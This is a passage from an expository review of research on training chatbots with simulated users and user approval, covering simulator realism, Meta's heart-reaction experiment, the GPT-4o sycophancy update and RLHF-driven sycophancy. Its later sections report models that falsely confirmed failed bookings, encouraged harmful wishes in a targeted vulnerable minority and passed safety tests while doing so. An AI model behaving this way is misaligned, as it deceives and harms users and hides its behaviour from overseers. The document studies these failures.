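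The researchers also built a harsher simulator, which accepted 33% of the policy's strategies instead of 52% and revealed less about the user's feelings and needs. Training with it produced worse models. The planning model scored 66.4 instead of 79.2, and the one without planning scored 19.8 instead of 61.7. The models trained on the easier users also did better when tested with the harsh users (59.6 against 44.7 for the planning models). Wang and colleagues suggest that a weak model rarely does anything a harsh user likes, so it gets little feedback to learn from. Real users are often reserved too, so making a simulator more realistic may make it worse for training.

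### Playing out the rest of the conversation

RLVER scores the conversation as a whole. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, score each reply by simulating what might follow it. For a reply $a_t$ in conversation $s_t$ with a user whose goal is $g$, the reward is

$$\text{MR}(a_t \mid s_t, g) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{future}}\big[\,R^*(s_t, a_t, \text{future} \mid g)\,\big]$$

$$R^* = \text{task score} - \min(\lambda \cdot \text{tokens},\, 1) + \text{judge's score}$$

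MR stands for "multiturn-aware reward". The task score compares the result with a reference, such as a target document or a correct solution. The second term penalizes the length of everything the user has to read and write. With $\lambda = 0.0005$, the value for code and maths, 1,000 tokens lower the reward by 0.5, and the penalty stops growing at 2,000 tokens. The last term is a language model's rating of qualities such as how engaging the assistant was.

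The reward plays a similar role to the Q-function in IterPO, but it comes from simulated futures instead of recorded conversations. Sampling these futures takes a lot of compute. Wu and colleagues used three continuations of up to two turns for each reply. Each turn includes a message from the simulated user and a reply from the model, so scoring one candidate can take 12 extra generations, plus the judging. Looking further ahead generally helped, but they considered two turns the best compromise between benefit and compute.

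They trained Llama-3.1-8B on pairs of replies in which one had a higher reward than the other, using GPT-4o-mini to simulate the user. The simulator's prompt included the goal and instructions to start with vague requests, make occasional mistakes and put in little effort.

| Model | Documents (overlap with target) | Code (pass rate, %) | Maths (accuracy, %) | Interactivity on documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
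| Untrained | 32.2 | 9.3 | 11.0 | 46 |
| Prompted to ask questions | 35.0 | 11.0 | 12.5 | 62 |
| Trained | 36.8 | 13.0 | 16.5 | 92 |

The largest gain is in interactivity, but a judge rates this, and the reward already included much the same quality. The gains in task performance are smaller but harder to dismiss, because task performance is scored against a reference.

Unlike most work in this area, the project tested the trained assistant with people. On Amazon Mechanical Turk, 201 participants each wrote a document with one of the three assistants, over at least eight turns. Participants using the trained model reported 17.6% higher satisfaction and finished 10.4% faster than those using the untrained one. They also finished 15.6% faster than those using the prompted model, which some found repetitive. Between the sixth and ninth turns, ratings of the trained model rose while those of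 the untrained model fell. One participant complained that the untrained model "just agreed with me on pretty much everything".

However, the trained model sometimes asks for clarification when it doesn't need to. On a separate question-answering test, it asked for clarification on 53% of ambiguous questions, up from 16%, but it answered 72% of clear questions directly, down from 90%.

A document or a piece of code gives the simulator a definite target. The job question has no target text, so the task score would have to come from a judge or from the simulated user's feelings.

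### Returning to a saved mental state

NeMo, the need-aware method from Bo and colleagues, simulates the next few turns of an emotional support conversation, where no reference exists. Its simulator, MindFlow, stores the user's state explicitly, as two numbers for how pleasant and how agitated the user feels and a short text describing how they understand the problem and what they plan to do. NeMo restores this state before it tries each candidate reply.

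The saved state also determines what the user needs. MindFlow assumes that people take in guidance best when moderately agitated. If $e$ is the user's agitation from 0 to 1, the weight on guidance is

$$w^{\text{cog}} = \left(\frac{e}{a}\right)^{ad}\left(\frac{1-e}{1-a}\right)^{(1-a)d}$$

and comfort gets the rest. (This is the paper's Beta curve written out.) Each user has their own $a$, the level at which they are most receptive, and $d$, which sets how quickly receptiveness falls away from it. With $a = 0.4$ and $d = 5$, guidance gets the full weight at an agitation of 0.4 but only 0.15 at 0.8. Under this rule, a question about savings would earn little from a user who had just stormed out of a meeting, and much more once they had calmed down.

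Bo and colleagues got the best results by looking two turns ahead. When they rewarded only the next change in the user's state, the average score fell from 79.1 to 75.4. But much of NeMo's improvement came from a warm-up stage before reinforcement learning. Another language model, given the simulated user's hidden needs, rewrote the policy's replies, and the policy learned to imitate the rewrites.

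| Simulated users | Untrained | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same kind as in training | 58.9 | 73.5 | 79.1 |
| Different receptiveness curves | 51.6 | 71.6 | 73.4 |

Reinforcement learning added 5.6 points with familiar users and 1.7 with unfamiliar ones. Variety among the simulated users also mattered, since the imitation stage reached only 60.6 when they all shared one curve.

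### How simulated users differ from people

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people and 31 simulators play customers in the same 165 airline and retail tasks, with the same service agent. They combined measures of behaviour, task outcomes and ratings into a similarity index from 0 to 100. Groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another, and the best simulator scored 76.0. More capable models were not reliably better at playing users.

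The simulators were too cooperative. They tended to provide all their details at once, and when the agent made a mistake, they tried something else, whereas people were more likely to object. This made the tasks easier, and the agent succeeded more often with simulated customers than with real ones. GPT-5.1 also overestimated the overall scores people gave by 18% of the scale.

Under GRPO, a simulator does harm when it inflates the ratings of bad conversations more than those of good ones, but not when it inflates every rating by the same amount. A simulated user who never objects to mistakes inflates ratings unevenly, because a conversation with a mistake scores nearly the same as one without it. Noise can then determine which of the two GRPO reinforces.

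Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found in *Lost in Simulation* that simulated users were also more polite and asked more questions than human users. Changing only the model that played the user moved the agent's success rate from 67.0% to 75.9%.

But their simulator made some tasks harder than they were with real users. On tasks where the agent had always failed in simulation, it succeeded with 30.8% of American participants. On tasks where it had succeeded 60% of the time in simulation, it succeeded with 39.0%. Some of this could be chance, since there were only three tasks at each level of difficulty and five simulated runs per task. The simulator's average error was also larger for speakers of African American Vernacular English (20.3 percentage points) than for speakers of Standard American English (11.7). The agent served the first group less well too, so a policy trained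 on such a simulator would learn most about the users it already serves best.

The participants in both studies were playing customers, so they had no money at stake and perhaps less reason to get angry. *Towards Real-world Human Behavior Simulation* (2026) instead compared simulators with records of real users and found the same bias. Simulated users were more polite, hedged more and avoided confrontation, and the researchers found them especially unrealistic in after-sales disputes. According to *Evaluating Multi-turn Human-AI Conversations*, CollabLLM's real users also differed from its simulated ones in that they wrote shorter and more fragmented sentences, changed direction unexpectedly and expressed more emotion.

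Simulated users can also be inconsistent. Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning*, describe simulated patients with depression who become cheerful after a few turns, and simulated students who adopt whatever learning style is easiest to teach. Either behavior corrupts the reward. For example, a policy trained with these patients learns that a few kind words are enough to help someone with depression.

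### Training the simulator

Abdulhai and colleagues tried to fix this by training the simulator with reinforcement learning. They rewarded it for each line that a language model judged consistent with the assigned persona. Consistency rose by 58.5% in open conversation, 20.6% for simulated students and 37.6% for simulated patients.

The researchers acknowledge that such a reward may penalise justified changes of mind. This would be a serious fault for the job question. The user in conversation B is annoyed by the hard questions at first but comes to value them. If the persona describes the user as determined to quit and averse to being challenged, a consistent simulator would keep the user annoyed, and the policy would learn to stop asking hard questions.

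*TRACER* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026) instead used real conversations as the standard. Its data were 8,040 training sessions and 3,866 test sessions between users and merchants' service agents on a mobile app. The outcome was whether the user left contact details, which 51.24% of real users in the test set did.

| Simulator | Users who left details | Outcome matched the real session |
|---|---|---|
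| Claude-4.5-Sonnet, prompted | 5.8% | 50.7% |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro, prompted | 40.8% | 56.4% |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro, prompted | 79.7% | 58.4% |
| TRACER, imitation only | 12.2% | 57.6% |
| TRACER, full training | 50.5% | 79.2% |

TRACER first learned to imitate real users' messages, then was trained with reinforcement learning. One part of the reward measured whether the simulated user ended with the same level of interest as the real one. Another compared how interest rose and fell in the two conversations, allowing one to move faster than the other.

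A simulated user can sound human but still make different decisions from a real one. When a general-purpose model played the user, annotators shown a real and a simulated conversation picked out the real one over 98% of the time. Training the simulator only by imitation cut this to 61.8%, but that version left contact details far too rarely. Full training brought it to 49.5%, which is no better than guessing. The simulator's patience also became more realistic, as the distance between its distribution of conversation lengths and the real one fell from 5.4 turns for the untrained model to 1.0.

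The researchers then had seven assistants talk to TRACER and to people playing users. The two rankings by conversion rate had a correlation of 0.955. That is good evidence that TRACER can be used to compare existing assistants, but Chen and colleagues leave using it as a training environment to future work. Training would also bring back the problem with logs, because TRACER learned how users responded to one company's service agent, and a policy under training will soon write replies unlike any in those records. Conversion here also means leaving a phone number, a sales outcome that may have little to do with satisfaction.

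*Profile-Driven User Simulation via Reinforcement Learning with Hierarchical Rewards for Task-Oriented Dialogues* trains a simulator on 72,296 financial sales calls, giving it a profile of each user's circumstances and personality and a topic to raise. Adding the profile and topic to imitation training cut perplexity, which is lower when a model assigns higher probability to real users' words, from 58.48 to 17.52. Some of this gain may be artificial. The researchers extracted the profiles from the calls themselves, so a profile can reveal what the user is about to say.

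Reinforcement learning then raised the match with the assigned profile from 0.843 to 0.926 and the naturalness score from 4.46 to 4.97 out of 5. Both measures were part of the reward, while perplexity, which was not part of it, barely changed (17.49). Perplexity can miss changes in behaviour over a whole call, but these results give little evidence that reinforcement learning made the users more realistic. The users were at least more demanding than prompted models, since on rare topics the service agent scored 3.49 with them and 4.18 to 4.45 with prompted models. However, imitation alone had already lowered the agent's score to 3.56.

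### Evidence from outside the simulator

A higher score from the simulator used in training may mean that the policy learned to help people or to exploit patterns in that simulator's behavior. Testing on a simulator with a different design helps to distinguish the two. On two simulators from other research groups, NeMo scored higher than the untrained model for progress in the user's thinking (58.5 vs. 51.2 and 48.3 vs. 38.1). In EIBench, by contrast, two models each ranked much higher when they also played the user.

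Adding more simulators cannot remove a bias that they all share. If nearly all of them are too polite, a policy that relies on users' politeness will pass every test. An average can also hide a policy that manipulates only the few simulated users who are susceptible to it.

Human judges can catch some of these problems. In one of NeMo's evaluations, four students read pairs of complete conversations and mostly preferred NeMo's to those of a model trained with RLVER. However, the conversations included the simulated user's messages, so a user who sounded grateful may have made the assistant look better. Judges who play the user avoid this, although they are still acting out someone else's problem.

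CollabLLM's trial is more convincing because participants worked with the trained assistant and judged their own documents. The sessions lasted 28 minutes on average. An equivalent trial for the job question would need people who are actually thinking of resigning, assigned at random to the trained or the untrained model. Their ratings at the end would test whether the simulator had predicted satisfaction correctly, but the researchers would have to contact them again months later to find out how their decisions turned out.

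## How models learn to game user approval

Replacing simulated users with real ones does not prevent reward gaming, in which a policy raises the measured reward without improving what the reward is meant to measure. People approve of useful replies, but they also approve of warm or flattering ones, and of false ones they cannot check. Training on approval reinforces all of these, and a model can learn to add a cheerful goodbye much more easily than it can learn to give good advice.

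### Hearts and goodbyes

The best-documented case in a real product is Meta's experiment with heart reactions. Han and colleagues wanted to train the Meta AI chatbot on its users' preferences instead of annotators' judgments. Users can hold a finger on a reply and choose an emoji. The researchers picked the heart, which they call a Love reaction, because its meaning seemed clear. Hearts are rare, but Meta has enough users for them to supply plenty of data.

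Hearts also seemed to be associated with long-term satisfaction. The researchers compared the reactions new users left on their first day with whether those users were still active 8 to 14 days later.

| First-day reaction | Change in the odds of staying, per 10-percentage-point rise in its rate |
|---|---|
| Heart | × 1.08 |
| Thumbs up | × 1.05 |
| Thumbs down | × 0.93 |

These associations are small. An odds ratio of 1.08 is the difference between 30% of users staying and 31.6%. The regression controlled for how much people used the chatbot on the first day, but people who like chatbots probably both leave more hearts and come back more. The result therefore doesn't show that earning more hearts would make users stay. Even if it did, staying is only a measure of engagement.

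The reward model, P[Love], reads up to ten turns of conversation and predicts whether the latest reply will get a heart. To test it, the researchers scored ten versions of the chatbot on 10,000 fixed prompts and compared the average scores with changes in how often users gave hearts in live tests. The correlation was 0.95. None of the ten versions had been optimised for hearts, so the test could not show what would happen once a policy was optimised for them. P[Love] was also known to be poor at distinguishing true answers from false ones, and it sometimes penalised justified refusals because few people give a heart to a refusal.

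Han and colleagues then trained three versions of Llama 3 70B that differed only in the weight on P[Love]. The weights on helpfulness and safety stayed at 0.7 and 0.3. For each prompt, the policy wrote four replies and learned from the best one, with a KL penalty. Meta then randomly assigned users to the three versions, and each version answered at least a million prompts.

| Weight on hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
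|---|---|---|---|
| Change in heart rate | | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The 95% confidence intervals for the gains in hearts run from 0.7% to 18.7% and from 18.7% to 37.4%. They are probably too narrow, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent even though one person may send many. The paper describes the fall in helpfulness as 4% and 16%, but these percentages mean little because the score comes from a Bradley-Terry model and has no natural zero. If the score kept that model's scale, a gap of 0.25 means annotators would prefer the version without hearts in about 56% of comparisons.

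Training on hearts made the chatbot's replies more cheerful and increased their use of exclamation marks, but barely changed their length. Both versions trained on hearts also ended their replies with a follow-up question about half as often. In one example, the high-scoring reply to a user's greeting says it was nice chatting and wishes the user a wonderful day. The version that gave hearts the most weight sometimes said goodbye several times in a row when a user's messages were unclear.

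This happens because people tend to leave a heart when they are ending a conversation that went well. In the training data, replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average reply to get one. This is the causal form of Goodhart's law. A contented user who is about to leave prompts both the goodbye and the heart, so a policy that says goodbye sooner doesn't make the conversation any better.

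The share of goodbyes rose by 2.1 percentage points. Even if each goodbye attracted twice the usual number of hearts, this increase would raise the heart rate by only about 2%, so most of the 28% rise must have come from other changes, such as the warmer tone. "Bye" is therefore better understood as an easily counted sign of a wider change. Han and colleagues saw no visible gaming in the version with a weight of 0.1, because it did not repeat its goodbyes, but it said "bye" almost three times as often as the baseline and already asked half as many follow-up questions.

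A more accurate reward model would not have solved this problem. The average P[Love] score rose by 18% and 33% in the two versions, and the version with the larger predicted rise also had the larger real increase in hearts. But hearts did not reliably indicate satisfaction. The published results of the live test include hearts but not whether users came back, even though return visits were part of the reason for choosing hearts. A policy like this would be a poor adviser for the user who is thinking of quitting their job, because conversation B works by ending its replies with questions.

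The largest gains in hearts came in role-play, relationship support and companionship, where a change of tone can also change the advice itself. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) found that training for warmth raised the share of wrong answers by 7.6 percentage points on ordinary prompts and by 11.0 points when the user had stated a belief. So a reward that seems to affect only tone may also make a model more likely to agree with its users' mistakes.

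### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model most people then used in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Three days later, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and the next day it began restoring the previous version.

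OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the company's account of what went wrong. OpenAI trains its models on several rewards at once, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the replies. The update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, along with changes meant to make better use of memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

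A made-up example shows how a modest change in weights could do this. Suppose the primary reward scores a frank reply 0.4 points above a flattering one, while the thumbs reward scores the flattering reply 1 point higher. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the frank reply leads by 0.12. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the flattering reply leads by 0.02. Training now favors the flattering reply, and GRPO can turn even a tiny lead into a strong push.

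OpenAI had several chances to notice the problem before the release. The update did well on automated tests, but none of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy. OpenAI also ran A/B tests, in which a small number of users tried the new version and seemed to like it. Those tests relied on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. If a thumbs-up sometimes rewards flattery, a test that counts these ratings will favour the more flattering model for the same reason that training did. Some expert testers reported that the model felt slightly off, but they were mostly concerned about its tone, and nobody explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI put more trust in the users' reactions and released the update, a decision it later called wrong.

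In its early assessment, OpenAI attributed the model's sycophancy to a combination of changes and said that user feedback likely contributed. It also said that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but that it had no evidence of a broad effect. OpenAI did not publish the weights, any measurements of sycophancy, or a comparison with a version trained without the thumbs reward, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the change that reward caused.

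### When training amplifies agreement

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out the conditions under which optimising a reward makes a model agree with users' mistakes more often. Take a prompt in which the user states something false, and divide the possible replies into those that agree and those that correct the user. Let $p$ be the probability that the starting model agrees. Under the KL-penalised objective used in most training on human feedback, the optimal policy changes this probability by

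$$p_{\text{new}} - p = \frac{p(1-p)\,(m_1 - m_0)}{p\,m_1 + (1-p)\,m_0}$$

Here $m_1$ is the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over the starting model's agreeing replies, and $m_0$ is the same average over its correcting replies. Agreement becomes more common exactly when $m_1$ is larger than $m_0$.

Suppose that every agreeing reply scores one point more than every correcting reply, and that $\beta = 0.5$. A model that agreed 20% of the time before training will agree 65% of the time afterward, while one that agreed 1% of the time will reach only 7%. Starting with a model that rarely gives in to users therefore offers some protection, though a strong enough reward will overcome it.

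A reward that favours correction on average can still increase agreement. Suppose that correcting replies always score 1. Most agreeing replies score 0, but one in ten is so charming that it scores 3, which makes their average 0.3. With a strong penalty for departing from the original model ($\beta = 2$), training lowers agreement from 20% to 17%. With a weaker penalty ($\beta = 0.5$), training favours the few charming replies so heavily that agreement rises to 58%. A short or cautious trial run could therefore show sycophancy falling even though further training on the same reward would increase it.

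Shapira and colleagues then tested public reward models for this tilt toward agreement. They used quiz questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's answer, and had a model write 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each. On roughly 30–40% of the prompts, the agreeing replies had the higher average score. They also sampled several replies from an ordinary model and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more replies increased agreement on prompts where the reward favoured it and reduced agreement on the rest, as the theory predicts.

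Human judgments favour agreement with a mistake, perhaps because the person judging likes a supportive reply or shares the mistake. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but did not test, that the bias is worse when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the reply, because that person's own belief is at stake. This would apply to thumbs and hearts, which always come from the person who wrote the prompt.

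### Where sycophancy comes from in newer models

Agreement is only a fault when the user is wrong or the question warrants some pushback. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) built a grader that first classifies the user's claim as valid, contested or false, then checks whether the reply agrees when it should not. Its verdicts matched the majority of three human labellers on 92% of 299 examples.

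The researchers used the grader to examine three collections of human preferences. The "gap" below is the share of comparisons in which people preferred the more agreeable reply minus the share in which they preferred the less agreeable one.

| Collection | Who chose | Gap, all claims | Gap, invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers in the role of a user | +10.6 points | +3.4 points |
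| Chatbot Arena | Real users comparing two models | +8.6 points | +23.4 points |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5 points | −2.3 points |

The overall preference for agreement is weak, and much of it comes from cases in which the user was right. This counts against the idea that people simply reward flattery. But in Chatbot Arena, people judge replies to their own messages, as users of a deployed chatbot do, and their votes showed a strong preference for agreement when the user's moral or interpersonal claim was invalid. The overall gap in that collection also grew from 7.8 points for low-stakes claims to 16.3 for high-stakes ones. This fits the conjecture about people who rate replies to their own prompts, although the three collections differ in many other ways. Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined the preferences but did not train a model on them.

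Researchers trained Llama 3.2 3B with GRPO on rubrics for 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, chosen because they seemed likely to favour sycophancy. After 1,000 steps, rubrics that promoted these values produced 2.95 percentage points more inappropriate agreement than rubrics that promoted their opposites, and the gap was still growing. For randomly chosen values, the difference could go in either direction. Written criteria can therefore teach a model to agree with people even without user ratings.

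Models can also become more sycophantic after training. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models, including Claude 4.6 Opus, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 3,298 messages written to draw out agreement. Adding a one-paragraph profile of the user before the message raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 points. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference. These results give some support to OpenAI's suspicion about memory. Without any profile, the models' rates of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.18% to 47.88%.

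Those messages were synthetic and deliberately difficult. The best recent source for rates in ordinary use is Anthropic's study of people who asked Claude for personal guidance in March and April 2026. An automatic classifier found sycophantic behaviour in 9% of these conversations, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. The rate was 18% when users pushed back against what Claude had told them, compared with 9% when they did not.

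Anthropic used these patterns to write synthetic conversations about relationships for training. Claude produced two replies to each, and another copy of Claude graded them against the company's written principles for its behaviour. To test the result, the researchers had new models continue from the first part of real conversations in which older models had been sycophantic. Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6 on relationships, and it improved on other subjects too. Many other things changed between the two models, so Anthropic does not attribute the whole improvement to this training. Users had shared the test conversations through the thumbs buttons, which Anthropic used here to find failures instead of to supply a reward.

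A model can become sycophantic without learning it from users. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) found that a model can pick up the habit from the model that generated its preference data, even when the data have nothing to do with agreement. Sycophancy may also be more than one habit. In *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) traced it to particular attention heads, the components that move information between parts of a text. One set of heads responded when the user stated an opinion, and a different set responded when the user only asked "Are you sure?" A developer who tests for only one kind of pressure could easily miss the other.

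### False bookings and dangerous encouragement

Hearts and agreement are visible in the text of a reply, but a policy can also exploit what users do not know. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) studied this in four simulated settings.

| Setting | What simulated users rewarded | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
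| Therapy-style chat | Support for a harmful wish, such as drinking or stealing | To encourage it, sometimes with practical tips |
| Booking a flight, hotel, table or event | Hearing nothing about an error | To claim that a failed booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of booking |
| Advice on trying something risky | A pleasant experience after taking the risk | To leave out the dangers |
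| Politics | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The policy was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had already been through safety training and initially behaved well in nearly all of these situations. In each round it held conversations of one or two turns, and a language model playing the user rated every reply from 1 to 10. The researchers labelled the best-rated sixteenth of conversations good and the worst-rated sixteenth bad, to imitate thumbs up and thumbs down. They then trained the policy with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, which makes good replies more likely and bad ones less likely without needing the two to be paired. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme.

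The booking case is the most relevant to ordinary products, because it doesn't require users with unusual tastes. The booking tool always failed, but users could not see this. They disliked hearing about errors, so a false confirmation earned a better rating than the truth. Any user can believe a false confirmation, and users give their rating before they discover that they have no ticket.

### Targeting the few who reward it

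Real users don't all reward bad advice, so Williams and colleagues split the simulated users in the therapy-style setting into two groups. Most gave high ratings to sensible advice. The rest, whose profiles described them as gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot, rewarded encouragement of their harmful wishes. Even when these users made up only 2% of the total, the model learned to encourage their harmful wishes while still giving everyone else appropriate advice.

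Invented ratings can show why the size of the group matters little. Suppose that susceptible users rate encouragement 9 and sensible advice 3, while everyone else rates encouragement 2 and sensible advice 8. If 2% of users are susceptible, a model that always gives sensible advice averages 7.90, and one that always encourages averages 2.14. A model that can tell the groups apart averages 8.02 by giving each the response it rates higher. The model therefore earns the highest reward by harming the susceptible users, but this raises the average by only 0.12, which a developer watching the overall score would hardly notice.

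The model could identify susceptible users without the word "gullible" in their profiles. In a further experiment, half of the users were susceptible, and their profiles differed from the others' only in favourite colour. The model learned to treat users who liked red differently from those who liked blue, and it learned this faster than in the original version. When users had no profiles and both groups opened with identical messages, the model used the conversation to tell them apart, but less accurately. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of those with the others.

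Training on this feedback often left scores on public tests of sycophancy and toxicity unchanged. When only 2% of users were susceptible, the trained model's scores were indistinguishable from the original's. These tests contain few of the cues that trigger the harmful behaviour, so they can easily miss it. When the researchers had the trained model write out its reasoning before replying, it nearly always justified the harmful advice as good for the user. It did this even though its training had not included such reasoning, and these justifications could also mislead a developer who read them.

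### Mitigations that failed or backfired

Williams and colleagues first tried mixing ordinary safety data into the training. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in therapy-style chats, even when safety data made up 75% of the total. It did improve the model's scores on the public tests, so the model looked safer but remained about as harmful to the users it targeted.

They then used GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations before the policy could learn from them. They tried a plain instruction to look for harm, a list of principles, and a five-point scale with a strict cut-off. They also tried using the rejected conversations as examples of what not to do. Filtering often helped, but no version was clearly the best.

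In the booking setting, filtering stopped the model from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded. Instead, the model learned to ask whether the user really wanted to go to New York in such weather. If the user dropped the plan, the model could avoid disclosing the error. The filter, GPT-4o-mini, often let such replies through, although the researchers had told it that the booking had failed and that hiding an error counted as deception.

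In therapy-style and political chats, the filter caught most of the openly harmful conversations. The policy still developed some harmful behaviour, because it learned from borderline conversations that had passed the filter and exaggerated the tendencies in them. Such a filter can therefore work well on individual conversations without preventing training from producing harmful behaviour.

### Would real users reward this?

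The obvious objection is that language models supplied all of the feedback. Williams and colleagues concede that some of their settings are unrealistic, in particular the booking tool that never works and the risky actions that always turn out to be enjoyable, but say they aimed to show that such behaviour can emerge, not to estimate how often it does. Their results with 2% of users also mean that the simulated feedback has to be realistic for only a small minority. Testing these settings on real people would be expensive and ethically doubtful, so Williams and colleagues point instead to concurrent research by Wen and colleagues, in which training on human feedback led models to mislead real annotators about whether answers were correct.

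The reply is reasonable for false bookings, since real users could not see the error either. It is weaker for targeting, because the simulated minority came with clear cues and consistently rewarded encouragement. Real users click rarely and erratically, and a rare group might not produce enough clicks for the policy to learn the pattern.

Simulated users also respond to flattery differently from people. *PRISM-X* (2026) found that simulated users were more sycophantic than the models they talked to, while human users were less sycophantic than the models. This suggests that simulations may exaggerate how readily people reward agreement. But human users and models also reinforced each other's sycophancy from turn to turn, whereas with simulated users the model became less sycophantic. Simulations could therefore miss some of the ways sycophancy escalates in real conversations.

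In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) provide the closest evidence from real users. They looked for conversations with Claude that could distort a user's beliefs, or in which the user handed over moral judgments or personal decisions to the model. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual when this potential was moderate or severe. A preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies also didn't reliably discourage replies with this potential. In a sample of 1.5 million conversations from December 2025, the most common way of distorting beliefs was sycophantic validation, such as agreeing with users that they were under surveillance.

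Fewer than one conversation in a thousand had severe potential to distort beliefs, and about one in 300 showed signs of a severely vulnerable user, both well below 2%. Williams and colleagues report that targeting showed little sign of fading as the susceptible group shrank, but they did not establish how small the group could get before targeting stopped. Sharma and colleagues' results are observational and cover only people who chose to leave feedback. They show that real users sometimes approve of harmful responses, but not that training on that approval produced the behaviour.

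Williams and colleagues repeated their experiments on Google's Gemma 2 models, which have up to 27 billion parameters, and harmful behaviour again increased sharply. All of these models date from 2024 and are small by current standards. There seems to be no direct replication by another group, or on a recent leading model.

### How strong the evidence is

| | Han and colleagues | OpenAI | Williams and colleagues |
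|---|---|---|---|
| Source of approval | Real users | Real users | Language models |
| Comparison | Random assignment to three reward weights | Old and new versions that differed in many ways | The same model before and after training |
| Published measurements | Yes | None of sycophancy | Yes |
| Behaviour | Cheerfulness and early goodbyes | Flattery and support for impulsive acts | Lies and dangerous advice |

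The evidence is strongest for the mildest behaviour. Meta's experiment comes close to proving that training on heart reactions changes how a chatbot talks to real people, because the researchers varied only the weight on those reactions and the effect grew as the weight increased. OpenAI's case involved more serious behaviour and many more people, but nobody outside the company can separate the effect of the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from that of the other changes. The most alarming results come from well-controlled experiments that didn't involve human users.

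In all three cases, the usual measurements looked good while the behaviour got worse. Hearts went up in Meta's live test, users liked OpenAI's new model, and the manipulative Llama models passed public tests of sycophancy. People noticed the problems mainly by reading what the models wrote, which is a practical way to find repeated goodbyes but is much less likely to reveal harmful advice that a model gives to one user in fifty.

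## Satisfaction now and satisfaction later

Even a perfect measure of satisfaction at the end of a conversation would miss what the user learns later. A user who believes a false booking confirmation rates the chatbot before arriving at the airport without a ticket. Honest advice has a similar problem. The user in conversation B gives the model's hard questions a 5, but may resign a month later and only then find out how long their savings last and whether the next job is any better.

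### A rating as a forecast

People who rate advice immediately are rating the outcome they expect from it. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue that a model can therefore earn a high rating either by helping the user towards a good outcome or by making them expect one. Training on immediate ratings rewards both, and raising expectations is often easier. Their method, Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation (RLHS), simulates an outcome and shows it to the rater before asking for a rating.

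The argument compares two estimates of how well things will go for the user. Let $z$ be the user's state of mind after the conversation and $s$ the actual state of the world, such as the job market. $EU(s,z)$ is the utility the user can expect if the world is in state $s$ and they act on what they now believe. In slightly simplified notation, the foresight and hindsight values are

$$V_{\text{foresight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b(\cdot \mid z)}\big[EU(s,z)\big] \qquad V_{\text{hindsight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim P^W}\big[EU(s,z)\big]$$

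In the foresight value, $s$ comes from the user's own beliefs $b$, which the conversation has influenced. In the hindsight value, it comes from a world model $P^W$, a language model that simulates what happens next. The user's state of mind affects the hindsight value only through what they do.

Suppose quitting is worth +1 to a user who finds a better job and −1 to one who doesn't, staying is worth 0, and the true chance of finding a better job is 30%.

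| Reply | Chance the user believes in | Decision | Foresight value | Hindsight value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering | 80% | Quits | +0.6 | −0.4 |
| Honest | 30% | Stays | 0 | 0 |

Flattery scores higher than honesty when the user rates a reply immediately, but lower when the rating is made in hindsight. The world model doesn't have to be accurate for the hindsight rating to favour honesty. If it put the chance at 45%, the flattering reply would still score lower, with a hindsight value of −0.1. An estimate of 60% would wrongly favour flattery, but the policy could not increase that error through its replies.

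This protection disappears if the world model's predictions depend on what the policy told the user. If the world model is given a transcript in which the policy calls the job market excellent, it may well adopt the 80% figure too, and training would again reward persuasion. Liang and colleagues therefore suggest leaving the conversation out of the world model's prompt.

How far ahead must the rater see? The paper bounds the error in comparing two policies after $N$ steps of hindsight:

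$$\text{error} \le \frac{\gamma^{N+1}(r_{\max} - r_{\min})}{1-\gamma}$$

If each step is a month, $\gamma$ is 0.9 and monthly rewards lie between 0 and 1, the total utilities of two policies can differ by at most 10. With no hindsight ($N = 0$), the error can be as large as 9. A year of hindsight reduces the maximum error to 2.5, and two years reduce it to 0.7.

### Selling televisions

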